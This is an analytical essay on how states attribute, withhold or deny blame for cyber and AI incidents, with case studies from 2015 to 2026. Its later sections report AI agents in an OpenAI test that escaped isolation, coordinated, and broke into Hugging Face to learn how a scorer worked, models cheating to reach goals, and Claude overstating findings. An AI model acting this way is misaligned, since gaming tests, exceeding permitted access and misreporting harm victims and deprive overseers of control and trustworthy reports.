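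Luo (2026) proposes that states regulate companies that provide computing power and cloud services as one way to meet their duty of due diligence. These companies can identify customers, keep records, monitor certain uses and cut off access in defined cases. Their duties would grow with the probability and likely severity of the harm, how much they know about the risk and how much control they have. The duty of due diligence would remain the state's, and Luo doesn't claim that international law binds the companies directly.

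This would address two of the main weaknesses in A's case, since records would help show whose agent did the damage and a tested shutdown procedure would help prove what B could have done. But neither measure would do much about an open-weight model running on someone's own computers. Customers may also reasonably object to a cloud company watching what they run, particularly if the government can demand the results. And a provider often can't tell whether an agent is testing a client's security or attacking a stranger.

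Rivals might find it easier to agree on a narrow duty to respond when notified of a harmful AI agent. Each state would name an office that answers at any hour, preserve the reported agent's logs, and suspend the agent within a fixed time if the evidence met an agreed standard. This duty would bind both sides equally and require no admission of fault. But A might send false reports to shut down B's successful companies, so the agreement would need a quick way to challenge a report and perhaps compensation for companies that had done nothing wrong.

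## Why governments sometimes decline to name a culprit

A government can notify another state about a harmful AI agent without telling its own public whom it suspects. Two weeks after an agent shuts down computers in state A's nine hospitals, for example, A's government may still not have publicly named a suspect. A newspaper reader in A would have trouble telling why.

| Situation | Does A have a view? | What the public hears | What B hears | Example |
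|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not knowing | No | The investigation continues | Perhaps some questions | Hugging Face's first notice in July 2026 |
| Non-attribution | Yes | "A state actor", or nothing | Nothing | Australia in 2019, reportedly |
| Confidential attribution | Yes | Usually nothing | A private accusation | China at diplomatic summits, reportedly |
| Company attribution | Perhaps | A private firm's accusation | The same accusation | Singapore in 2025 |

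These situations can overlap. A might accuse B in private, say nothing at home and hope that a security company publishes the name. Rupp and Paulus (2023), in *Official Public Political Attribution of Cyber Operations*, list several ways to accuse a state privately, such as summoning its ambassador or delivering a formal protest. They also warn that governments may rely on outsiders to make accusations for them. The agent may also have belonged to one of A's own hospitals, in which case there is no culprit to name.

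### How a government decides

Egloff and Smeets think a government should first settle what it wants from an accusation. It might want to establish a norm, deter the attacker, make the attacker spend time and money, help others defend themselves, bring allies together or show that its intelligence agencies are competent. It then has to consider its intelligence, the severity of the incident, the geopolitical situation and what it can do after the announcement. They offer no formula for combining these and doubt that a scoring system would work.

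A Dutch case illustrates this. On 13 April 2018, Dutch officers caught four men from the GRU, the Russian service blamed for NotPetya, in a car near the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. The car contained equipment for hacking the organisation's network. The Netherlands expelled the men but said nothing publicly until 4 October, when officials displayed copies of their passports and a receipt for a taxi from a GRU barracks to a Moscow airport.

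The intelligence was easy to publish because it came from the men themselves. A press conference would have been much harder if the Dutch had learned of the plan by hacking the GRU. The incident's low severity was a reason to stay silent, since the men had not intended to disable critical infrastructure or release destructive malware. But the Dutch also had reasons to go public, because the organisation had been testing samples from the nerve agent attack in England and they had their own dispute with Russia over the airliner shot down over Ukraine in 2014. They also used the six months to organise support. The United States indicted seven GRU officers on the day of the announcement, and by the next day seventeen other states and two international organisations had backed the accusation in some way. An outsider in June 2018 could easily have mistaken this preparation for a decision to stay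 silent.

The part of the framework most useful for AI accidents may be a scale of state responsibility that Egloff and Smeets borrow from the researcher Jason Healey. It has ten steps, from a state that forbids an operation and will help to stop it, through one that knowingly ignores it, to one that carries it out with its own forces. A less responsible state is harder to accuse publicly, because it has less control over what happened and can more easily deny involvement. An incident in which a company's agent escapes from a test would usually fall near the least responsible end.

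### Reasons to stay silent

Publishing evidence can expose a government's own sources, and Egloff and Smeets point out that it can also stop an ally from monitoring the same hackers. Publication sometimes helps intelligence agencies, which can learn a lot by watching an exposed group clean up, but this requires planning.

An accusation can also damage trade or start a round of retaliation. If a government has already complained in private, the other side may take a public accusation as a deliberate escalation. A government may also stay silent because it does the same thing itself. Allies routinely spy on each other's networks, and international law barely restricts peacetime espionage, so a government that condemns spying in general will look hypocritical. Egloff and Smeets recommend that governments choose cases involving conduct they are willing to give up themselves.

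EU Cyber Direct's *Striking the Right Balance* points out that a government may decline to name a culprit to keep its threshold for responding vague, so that attackers can't stay just below it. Naming a terrorist group for a minor attack may give it the publicity it wanted. An early accusation can prejudice a trial, and Rupp and Paulus add that it may affect whether victims can claim on their insurance, as Merck's insurers argued. A government that names the wrong state also has less credibility the next time it accuses one.

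### Reasons to speak

The evidence that naming attackers deters them is poor, though governments often say it does. Egloff and Smeets cite a Columbia University project on nine hacking groups, which concluded that if disclosures were meant to deter similar behaviour, they "unequivocally failed". The groups did pause their operations, however, so exposure seems to have delayed them.

Helping defenders is a stronger reason to speak publicly. Anne Neuberger, then head of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency (NSA), explained that network administrators have far more flaws than they have time to fix, and that they move faster on a flaw when they hear that a foreign intelligence service is using it. Much of the benefit comes from the technical details, but by her account naming the state also helps.

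Silence can also weaken norms, because if governments tolerate a kind of behaviour for years, others may conclude that it is acceptable. But Egloff argues in an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations that repeatedly accusing the same few countries gives the public a skewed picture of who attacks whom, and may entrench hostility towards those countries.

Domestic pressure often determines when a government goes public. According to Egloff and Smeets, security companies will usually keep a victim's identity secret but the media will not, and a campaign with victims in several countries is hard to hide. A government that expects the story to come out may prefer to release it first.

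### What 164 accusations leave out

Rupp and Paulus collected 164 official public attributions of cyber operations by four countries. The United States made 109, Germany 32, Australia 17 and Japan 6. Only some of the 164 mentioned evidence, and only a few stated how confident the government was. The four countries increasingly made accusations jointly with others.

The counts don't show how often governments stay silent. Japan's number may be low because it suffered fewer attacks than the United States, identified fewer attackers or withheld more names. Rupp and Paulus say that public accusations are probably only a fragment of the total. They also exclude statements that name no state, such as one by Scott Morrison, then Australia's prime minister, about a "sophisticated state-based cyber actor". To measure how often governments stay silent, researchers would need the cases in which a government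 had privately reached a conclusion, and those usually become known only through leaks or archives.

### The stolen personnel records and the 2015 agreement

In June 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had copied many of the federal employee records it keeps. The hackers turned out to have taken background-check data on 21.5 million people, including details of their finances and foreign contacts, and 5.6 million sets of fingerprints.

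James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, called China the leading suspect that month and said the United States would not have hesitated to do the same given the chance. Even so, the administration then decided against a formal accusation. The Washington Post reported in July that officials were reluctant to reveal their evidence and saw the theft as traditional espionage, unlike the theft of trade secrets. China denied responsibility.

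The administration was much less discreet about commercial theft. It had indicted five Chinese military officers in 2014 for hacking American companies, and Egloff and Smeets credit the indictment with speeding up talks and making the issue a priority for the two presidents. But China also responded by suspending a joint working group on cyber issues. In late August 2015, newspapers reported that Washington was preparing sanctions against Chinese companies that had profited from stolen secrets. President Xi Jinping, who was due to visit in September, first sent a senior security official, Meng Jianzhu, for several days of talks.

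On 25 September, Xi and President Obama announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the cyber theft of intellectual property to give its companies a commercial advantage. They also set up a regular dialogue on cybercrime, with a hotline. The agreement did not forbid spying on governments, so it would have allowed the theft of the personnel records.

Accounts differ on whether China complied. The security company CrowdStrike reported attempted intrusions into American companies beginning the day after the announcement. FireEye, another security company, found in 2016 that intrusions by groups in China had fallen sharply, but that the fall had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. It suggested that Xi's military reforms and earlier American exposure of Chinese hacking had both contributed. In 2018 a senior NSA official, Rob Joyce, said China was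 well outside the agreement's bounds. China maintained that it opposed such theft. Commercial hacking probably did decline for a while, with the agreement as only one cause, and some of the remaining hackers probably became harder to detect.

American silence about the personnel records probably avoided a quarrel just before the summit, but the threat of sanctions over a separate issue seems to have done more to bring Meng to Washington, and so to secure the agreement. The two governments made progress on conduct that the United States was willing to condemn publicly, but not on conduct it wanted to continue itself.

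### Australia's parliament and Singapore's infrastructure

In February 2019, Prime Minister Scott Morrison told Australia's parliament that a "sophisticated state actor" had hacked its network and those of the main political parties, but he did not name the country. In September, Reuters reported that Australian intelligence had concluded in March that China's Ministry of State Security was responsible. According to Reuters, the intelligence report recommended secrecy to protect trade with China, which bought more than a third of Australia's exports. Reuters also said the government had shared the findings with the United States and Britain. China denied involvement.

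If the Reuters report is right, Australia did not publicly name a culprit but confidentially told its allies whom it blamed. The report relies on five unnamed people with direct knowledge of the investigation, and Rupp and Paulus use the story as an example of an accusation that does not count as official. Trade does not fully explain Australia's public silence either, because in December 2018, only two months before the parliament hack became public, Australia had joined the United States and Britain in accusing the same ministry of stealing commercial secrets. Perhaps a joint accusation seemed less risky than one Australia would have had to lead, or perhaps ministers considered hacking a parliament ordinary espionage.

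On 18 July 2025 Singapore's minister for national security, K. Shanmugam, announced that a group called UNC3886 was attacking the country's critical infrastructure. He did not say which country the group worked for, although Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, had already publicly linked it to China. Shanmugam later explained that naming a country was not in Singapore's interest at that point. China's embassy rejected the reports that connected the group to China.

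This approach gave defenders a name they could use to look up the group's known techniques. It also meant Beijing did not have to answer a formal accusation from Singapore. But it left the public dependent on Mandiant's judgement, which Singapore's government neither confirmed nor corrected. Security companies have their own interests. Egloff and Smeets cite research that found these companies report far less on attacks against civil society than on other attacks.

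Companies may attribute incidents even more often with AI, because developers hold evidence that governments lack. Anthropic, for example, disclosed the espionage campaign in which suspected Chinese state hackers used Claude Code. If a developer traces harm to a customer in a rival country, the accusation may be public before the developer's government has decided whether to make one.

### Rivals that hide a clash together

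A victim and an attacker may both want to keep quiet about an attack. In *Secret Wars* (2018), the political scientist Austin Carson argues that rivals sometimes tacitly help each other hide their clashes, because publicity would make a conflict harder to contain. His best-known example is the Korean War, in which Soviet pilots fought American pilots over northern Korea from November 1950. The Soviet Union disguised its planes with Chinese or North Korean markings and kept them away from areas where its pilots might be captured. American intelligence knew about the pilots, but the US government did not expose them.

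Carson gives two reasons why keeping a clash secret can limit escalation. Voters and legislators who don't know about the clash can't demand revenge. Each government can also see the other's effort to keep the secret and take it as a sign that the other wants to avoid a larger war. The two sides don't need an agreement to do this. The United States only had to notice the disguise and not expose it.

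The theory fits cyber operations in some ways. Citing Carson, Egloff and Smeets write that a government can limit escalation by refusing to acknowledge something already exposed. *A sliding scale of secrecy* uses the cyberattacks that Iran and Israel exchanged in 2020 and 2021 to examine why both attackers and defenders choose positions between silence and full publicity.

But few others could see the encounters between Soviet and American pilots. A cyberattack on hospitals or phone companies is harder to hide because it has thousands of witnesses. The silence can also hurt third parties. If A and B agreed to hide an accident with an AI agent, other countries would keep running the same agent without a warning, much as Sweden received no warning after Chernobyl.

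A government may also use a private meeting to hint at responsibility it publicly denies. By December 2024, American officials had publicly accused China of placing hackers, known as Volt Typhoon, inside the networks of US ports, water utilities and other infrastructure. China publicly denied it. At a meeting in Geneva that month, Chinese officials connected the intrusions to American support for Taiwan, the Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025. The remarks were indirect, but the Americans present took them as an admission and a warning.

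This is the American side's account of ambiguous words, so it is weak evidence of what China meant. But if the Americans understood correctly, they learned the likely motive, which no public exchange had revealed. After an AI accident, B might likewise use a private channel to admit that one of its agencies had run the agent, if a public admission would be too humiliating. The participants should not count on secrecy for long, since a newspaper reported the Geneva exchange within four months.

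### The outages of November 2026

A government's silence about a culprit is hardest to interpret when officials say there was no attack. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, several large American computer systems failed, and those responsible for them gave different explanations. ABC News' *What to know about recent tech outages spurring cyberattack fears* (2026) lists most of them.

| Date | What failed | Explanation |
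|---|---|---|
| 11 November | Microsoft's email and office services | A technical fault |
| 13 November | Air traffic communications, which grounded all US flights for hours | New cabling work flooded an older system with data |
| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase's systems, delaying transactions at several banks | A "software bug" |
| 17 November | Apple's payment and storage services, among others | An internal update |
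| 17 November | A classified NSA network | "Scheduled routine maintenance" |

*Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech* (Matishak, 2026) reported fears in both parties that foreign adversaries were secretly responsible for the failures. These fears had some basis because the United States was at war with Iran, and U.S. agencies had warned that Iranian hackers were targeting infrastructure, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real Reason Why Everything Seems to Be Crashing* notes. Senator Rick Scott, a Republican, wrote that Americans "feel like they're not getting the whole story" and that he felt the same, according to *What we know about why everything seems to be breaking at once* (Waldvogel, 2026).

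On 18 November, the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, told a House committee that the outages were separate and came from maintenance and technical changes. Based on what officials then knew, he said, they were "not a coordinated or state-sponsored attack". An FBI deputy director, Christopher Raia, testified that agents had joined the investigations on the first day and found no sign of malicious activity. The White House's *No Indication of a Cyberattack* (2026) repeated the message.

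Outside experts mostly accepted the official account, with reservations. In ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026), some analysts called it plausible, but Vasant Dhar, a data scientist at New York University, complained that no one had "fully explained anything". In *Recent Outages Have Economic Causes* (2026), Schneier rejected the idea of an attack but made an exception for the NSA's network, whose details the public will probably never learn. EconoTimes' *Clayton Says U.S. Outages Show No Signs of a Coordinated Cyberattack* (2026) reports that Clayton linked the NSA failure to patching software flaws, while the agency mentioned only maintenance. The two descriptions are compatible, since patching is a kind of maintenance.

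### Telling "no culprit" from a withheld one

A denial is informative only if a government with something to hide is less likely to issue one than a government with nothing to hide. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10% chance that a government is passing off a foreign attack as an accidental outage. If the outage were a genuine accident, the government would deny an attack 95% of the time. If it were concealing an attack, it would deny it half the time and refuse to comment the other half. Its denial then lowers the chance of a concealed attack only from 10% to about 5.5%.

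A technical explanation that outsiders can check is much stronger evidence. If outside engineers could confirm one after 60 of 100 accidents but only 3 of 100 concealed attacks, their confirmation would lower the chance of a concealed attack from 5.5% to about 0.3%. If no such explanation appeared, the chance would rise to about 12%. But when an agency never publishes details, whatever happened, outsiders can't learn anything from its silence, so for a classified network like the NSA's the chance would stay at 5.5%.

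Another clue is who agrees with the government. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, attributed the outages to how quickly AI was changing cybersecurity. His statement is better evidence than another from the White House would have been, because he can see classified information and had a political reason to expose a cover-up by a Republican administration. The companies' accounts also help, although a company might have its own reasons to hide a break-in.

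In the American, Australian and Singaporean cases, officials admitted that there had been an attack but did not name the country responsible. Denying the attack itself is a much larger lie, because everyone who repaired the damage has to stay silent. In November, that would have included staff at Microsoft, JPMorgan and Apple, and the engineers who worked on the air traffic network. An attack on the NSA alone would have been far easier to hide.

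Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin later said the administration would ask companies to share more information about big patches before installing them, which makes sense if patches caused the outages. Expelling diplomats or imposing sudden sanctions without a clear reason would have suggested that a rival state was responsible. By early December, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Is AI Breaking the Internet?* still gave patching as the apparent cause. On the public evidence, the outages were very probably what officials said they were, though this is least certain for the NSA's.

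### What silence costs

Silence does more serious harm to other potential victims than to deterrence, though the loss of deterrence is the most familiar objection. A government can avoid most of the harm to other victims by publishing the flaw and the attacker's methods without naming the country, as Singapore's approach allowed. The loss of deterrence may be one of the smaller drawbacks if public accusations deter as little as the Columbia project suggests, and a government can also include a threat in a private accusation.

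Distrust is harder to avoid, because people who learn that their government hid one attacker have a reason to doubt it when it says there was none. Australia's silence in 2019 may have been sensible for trade, but it makes the government a little less believable the next time it says it doesn't know who was responsible. An outside body could help by confirming a government's account, if governments let it see the evidence.

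Leaks could also plausibly make later blame harsher, because the public learns about the attack and the concealment together, and ministers may feel they must be tough on the rival to make up for having hidden it. The cases offer little support for this. The Reuters story did not cause an immediate break between Australia and China. Their relations collapsed the next year, and the quarrel over COVID-19 was among the main reasons. In September 2018 President Trump's national security adviser, John Bolton, openly blamed China for the stolen personnel records, but the United States and China were already in a trade war by then, so it is hard to say how much the earlier silence contributed.

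When a government leaves its suspicions to anonymous officials, it loses control over how certain they sound, and leaks can make an accusation sound firmer than it was. The Council on Foreign Relations essay on the outages says that French authorities had attributed to Iran an attack that spoiled food in hundreds of supermarket refrigerators. The headline of the Reuters story it links to said only that French officials suspected Iran, according to sources.

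Much of this depends on whether a government admits that it is withholding something. Shanmugam told Singaporeans that he would not name a country and roughly why, so a leak could have revealed the name but not a deception. If A's health minister says that nobody knows whose agent shut down the hospitals while A's government is protesting to B's ambassador about it, a leak will reveal both the name and the deception.

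## Whether blame follows the developer's country

In November 2025, Anthropic announced that Chinese state hackers were using its model Claude for espionage. In July 2026, OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, ending five days of uncertainty about whom to blame. Blame did not follow the developer's country in these cases, since both developers are American and hardly anyone held the United States responsible for either incident.

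### The breach of Hugging Face

The breach happened during an internal test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had deliberately made its models less likely to refuse such work. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called the result an "unprecedented cyber incident" and said the models had been trying to get the test answers. OpenAI gave a fuller account on 26 August in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), calling the breach a "warning shot" and saying that no human had directed the agents. It also admitted that an internal team had seen agents exchanging unauthorised messages in late May, about six weeks before the breach. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July hadn't understood how serious this was.

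OpenAI let two people from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research spend six days at the company checking part of the story. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked more than to steal the answers. Some agents recognised that the attack was outside their task and took part anyway. The explanation of the motive therefore changed within five weeks, but in both versions nobody at OpenAI wanted the break-in.

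The check was limited because OpenAI chose which dates the investigators could examine and could remove any non-public information from their report. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, and acknowledged that it had worried about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators. It stood by its conclusions and said that OpenAI had removed nothing important beyond what the report noted.

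Before OpenAI came forward, the victim, Hugging Face, assumed that people were behind the attack. It reported the attack to law enforcement and wondered whether the attacker had used a commercial model with its safeguards broken or an open-weight one. Forlini (2026) reported on 20 July, in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that chief executive Clement Delangue thought his staff had stopped the agents before "the initiating humans" got involved. A day later it turned out that no humans had initiated the attack. Delangue then thanked OpenAI for its collaboration in a statement that OpenAI published with its own.

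Delangue's mistake was reasonable, since nearly every sophisticated intrusion until then had had a human attacker. Still, it suggests that investigators may assume intent during the first days of an AI accident. Hugging Face did so without naming a country, but a government with a hostile neighbour might have blamed that neighbour.

### American reactions

The White House reacted mildly. President Trump's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, received a briefing and was monitoring the situation, according to a news report republished by the Office of Representative Lieu. In August the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told a security conference that everyone was working towards the same goal and that industry had been sensitive to the risks, according to CyberScoop.

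Members of Congress were harsher, mainly towards OpenAI. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, opened an investigation and called the company "reckless" for continuing its tests after detecting rogue behaviour, according to the Deccan Chronicle. Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that he gave it until 1 October to answer 16 questions. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, raised the possibility of a federal crime. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026), he also complained, citing the New York Times, that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the outside audit. California sued the company on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

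Others wanted new rules for the whole industry. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act" with accredited auditors and a new federal post to oversee AI security. According to the Senate Commerce Committee, Senator Maria Cantwell argued that government experts, including those at the national laboratories, should lead the testing of advanced models. Representative Casar's office published a letter that warned of serious implications for national security and asked OpenAI to release its logs. These politicians spoke of national security but attributed the danger to an American company's carelessness and to the technology itself, not to an enemy.

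China still entered the discussion, but as a competitor. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai, which it ran on its own computers. On 4 August a group of senators wrote to several cabinet members and White House officials about the government's opaque restrictions on American models. In the letter, published by the Office of Senator Warner (2026), they warned that customers might turn to cheaper and more predictable Chinese models. The Office of Senator Gillibrand's copy, *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), cites the breach as an example and calls the uncertainty "an opening for the PRC".

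Commentators drew opposite lessons from the episode. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, concluded that safeguards on American models had hurt the defenders and made the country less competitive, though Hugging Face itself had said its experience was not an argument against safety measures on commercial models. In *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, Sherman (2026) warns against sorting models into good and bad by country of origin. He accepts that Chinese models may contain hidden weaknesses, but points out that a ban on them would have deprived an American company of the tool it needed.

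Cody (2026) came closest to blaming the American state, writing in *The AI Attack Was American But the Defense Was Chinese* that "Washington built this outcome". He argues that the government had pressed companies to strengthen their safeguards. In June it had blocked the distribution of two Anthropic models over a reported way around their safeguards and had asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models later involved in the breach. This pressure may help explain why Hugging Face had trouble getting help, but it can't explain the attack, because OpenAI had switched off those safeguards for its test.

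According to The Jerusalem Post, Democrats and some conservative supporters, including former adviser Steve Bannon, thought Trump's response was inadequate and blamed his ties to the technology industry. Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that the White House's confidential plan for overseeing advanced models included no process for telling the public about incidents. But failing to regulate a company is very different from attacking someone, and none of these critics accused the government of ordering, approving or knowing about the breach.

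### Chinese and European reactions

Chinese state media presented the breach as a story about a helpful Chinese model. *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026), published on 23 July in the state-run Global Times, quoted an expert who saw structural flaws in America's closed approach to AI. It also quoted a call for the two countries to work together on monitoring and responding to risks. *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed* (Wei, 2026), written for the South China Morning Post by a former correspondent for Chinese state television, stressed the irony that Washington had spent months calling such models a threat.

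Other Chinese coverage was more varied. A survey by the newsletter ChinaTalk found that state-led accounts on the social network Weibo promoted hashtags about OpenAI losing control, and the news agency Xinhua wrote that the Chinese model had "saved the day". But Science and Technology Daily, a government ministry's newspaper, gave a neutral, fairly technical account. Zhou Hongyi, co-founder of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, said Chinese models beating American ones was not the main lesson. He worried more about agents that never tire, and wanted automatic shutdowns and stricter disclosure of incidents.

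The claim that GLM-5.2 defended Hugging Face is exaggerated. A Hugging Face executive told CNBC that the model had helped to contain the attack quickly, but Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who read the investigators' reports closely, found no evidence that it helped significantly during the attack. ChinaTalk concludes that the model mostly helped afterwards, in working out what had happened. This fits Hugging Face's first notice, which describes using the model to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events.

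Chinese officials said much less than the media. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 22, 2026* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) contains no mention of the breach, although it was held just after OpenAI's announcement and Lin spoke about AI and rules for cyberspace. He criticised the politicisation of technology the next day, but in response to an American accusation against the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Beijing had little to complain about, since the known victims were not Chinese and the story made a Chinese company look good. It may also have held back because the two presidents were due to meet in September.

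No European government appears to have blamed Washington publicly either. The British think tank Chatham House argued in *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) that a model's behaviour matters more than where it was built, and that Britain should not copy any American ban on Chinese models. It cited research by the British government's AI Security Institute, which found that every model it tested sometimes cheated to reach a goal. In Cyprus, Politis' *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* treated the breach as a sign that rules made for conflicts between states might soon be outdated.

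All of this is weak evidence about blame between countries because Hugging Face is an American company. The American government had no foreign state to accuse, and foreign governments had few injured citizens to speak for. The breach of Australia's Medicare portal is a better test because OpenAI's agent crossed a border. Australia did not blame the United States for it. Axios also mentions an OpenAI agent's hack of a German wiki, which caused no comparable diplomatic dispute. But Australia and Germany are American allies, so these cases don't show how a rival would have responded.

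### The Claude espionage campaign

Anthropic published its account of the espionage campaign on 13 November 2025. It had noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and concluded "with high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible. The group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against roughly thirty targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work, while people stepped in for a few important decisions. It said the hackers had deceived Claude by pretending to be a security company doing legitimate tests. Anthropic closed their accounts and informed the authorities and the affected organisations.

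Blame went mainly to China, the operator's country. The accusation came from a company, and no government appears to have published a matching one. American politicians still took it up. A House committee asked Anthropic to testify the next month about a foreign adversary's use of its model. Senator Chris Murphy instead called for urgent regulation of AI, so even a rival's deliberate operation led at least one politician to consider the technology in general.

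China's foreign ministry said it was not familiar with the report and that China opposed hacking. It usually gives a similar answer when a foreign company or government accuses China.

Some security researchers doubted Anthropic's account. The report contained no addresses, file signatures or other technical details that defenders could compare with their own records, and it didn't explain how Anthropic had linked the group to the Chinese state. Critics wondered why Chinese intelligence would use an American service whose owner could watch everything it did. Others doubted that Claude had worked as independently as the company claimed, and Anthropic itself said that the model had overstated its findings and sometimes invented login details. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told Murphy that people who wanted to regulate open models out of existence were manipulating him.

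Doubts about how much Claude did on its own hardly affect the question of blame. If people had done half the work instead of a tenth, they would still have been spying. The missing evidence about the group's identity matters more. Anthropic could see the hackers' accounts and instructions, which outsiders couldn't, so it may well have been right. But it was also accusing a customer of misusing Anthropic's product, and the accusation drew attention away from the company's failure to stop the misuse for some time. Anthropic had commercial and political interests in the story because it sells AI for security work and supports restrictions on China's access to advanced chips.

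### What separates the two cases

| | Hugging Face breach | Claude campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | OpenAI, American | Anthropic, American |
| Operator | OpenAI | Suspected Chinese state hackers |
| Intent | Nobody ordered the break-in | Espionage |
| Victims | Mainly one American company | About thirty organisations in several countries |
| How the operator became known | It confessed | The developer accused it |
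| Main target of blame | OpenAI | China |

Since both developers were American, the developer's nationality can't explain why blame differed between the two cases. Nationality may still have an effect that isn't visible in two cases with American developers. If both models had been Chinese, for instance, American officials might have blamed China both times.

Intent and the operator's identity are the most likely explanations, but both differed between the cases, so it is unclear which mattered more. A case in which a Chinese company broke in by accident would separate their effects, and so would one in which American spies used Claude against China. The victim's identity probably matters less than either, at least among allies, because Australia responded to the Medicare breach much as American politicians responded to the one at Hugging Face, by demanding answers from OpenAI.

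How each company disclosed its incident may have affected the response. OpenAI's admission was more believable because it damaged the company's reputation and gave Congress and California grounds to pursue it. Anthropic was mainly accusing someone else, so readers had more reason to want proof. But each company controlled most of the evidence about its own incident. If OpenAI had said nothing, Hugging Face might have kept looking for human attackers.

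Incidents can be sorted without asking whom to blame. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, propose eight criteria for deciding whether an incident needs an international response, none of which depends on the developer's nationality. The criteria include whether the developer lost control, how severe the harm was and whether it spread across borders. When they tried the criteria on ten cases, AI-assisted espionage by a state qualified immediately. The Hugging Face breach was not among the cases, but it would probably qualify too, because a developer's loss of control triggers escalation even before the extent of the harm is known.

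### If the company had been Chinese

Suppose the July breach had happened as it did, except that the company running the test was in Beijing. Hugging Face finds the intruders and reports them to law enforcement without knowing whose they are. Five days later the Chinese company announces that its agents escaped from a test.

The closest real-world evidence comes from a dispute over distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. In April 2026 Kratsios accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American AI technology, and China's foreign ministry called the accusation a slanderous smear, according to The Peninsula's *China calls US accusations of AI technology theft 'baseless'* (2026). In July Kratsios accused Moonshot of copying one of Anthropic's models. In early September two security agencies and the FBI named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory,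 according to Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026).

American security agencies named particular Chinese companies but treated the alleged copying as a problem with Chinese companies as a group. The Chinese government responded on the companies' behalf each time. *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Announcement of Plans to Investigate*, from China's Ministry of Commerce, accused Washington of stigmatising Chinese companies and imposing sanctions on fabricated grounds. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by the American research centre CSET, the ministry denied that Chinese companies had copied American models while also arguing that the practice was common in both countries.

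A distillation campaign can only be deliberate, so the quarrel is weak evidence of how the United States would treat an accident. In the survey by Jardine and colleagues, Americans were readier to retaliate against China than against Britain. That is some further reason to expect suspicion, but the survey, too, was about attacks rather than accidents. American officials would most likely stress the company's nationality, and Beijing would most likely defend the company. Whether American officials would believe the company's claim of an accident is conjecture.

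The timing of the company's confession could greatly change how likely a state operation seems. Suppose, with invented numbers, that investigators see a 20% chance that the breach was a state operation with the company as cover. A company covering for a state would confess before anyone had traced the agents in only 2 of 100 cases, because silence is safer. A company that had a real accident would confess that early in 40 of 100. An early confession therefore lowers the chance of a state operation from 20% to about 1%.

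Suppose the company says nothing until investigators have traced the agents to it, and then claims an accident. It would make that claim after 80 of 100 such state operations and 95 of 100 such accidents. Together with its earlier silence, this claim puts the chance of a state operation at about 26%, higher than before. A government could exploit this by ordering an early confession. If it did so in 20 of 100 operations, an early confession would lower the chance only to about 11%. Even then, a company that came forward as quickly as OpenAI did would have a much better case than one that waited.

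A believable accident might still lead to a ban on Chinese models. Chatham House wrote in July that the Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban, even though there had been no known accident with a Chinese model. A ban would have powerful opponents. The Global Times article cites a Politico report that almost 200 American technology companies had asked the government not to cut off access to Chinese open-weight models. Chatham House cites an investor's estimate that 80% of start-ups using open models depend on Chinese ones. These companies would have good reason to tell Congress that one developer's mistake didn't make every Chinese model dangerous.

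### If an American agent broke into a Chinese company

In the opposite case, an OpenAI agent escapes from a test and breaks into a company in Shanghai. Leading American developers don't officially offer their services in mainland China, so the agent would probably come from abroad. It would look like a foreign intrusion to Chinese investigators from the start. In the United States, by contrast, investigators might first suspect a local user of a Chinese model, because Chinese models are common there.

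Chinese officials already say that American technology companies serve the US government. In March 2026 a journalist asked about reports that the Pentagon was talking to AI companies about automated reconnaissance of China's power grids. In its reply, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said that Washington asks major companies "to directly serve US geopolitical, political and military targets". At first, it would be hard to tell an agent that really was looking for test answers from one that was mapping a network for the Pentagon.

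A long essay from an outlet under Chinese state television took a similar view of Anthropic on 30 August. According to ChinaTalk, it portrayed the company as a tool of Washington's AI arms race and rejected the idea that an American company should define AI safety. Science and Technology Daily had published its restrained report on the Hugging Face breach the day before. Beijing could therefore draw on either interpretation and treat an accident in Shanghai as a shared technical danger or as American aggression.

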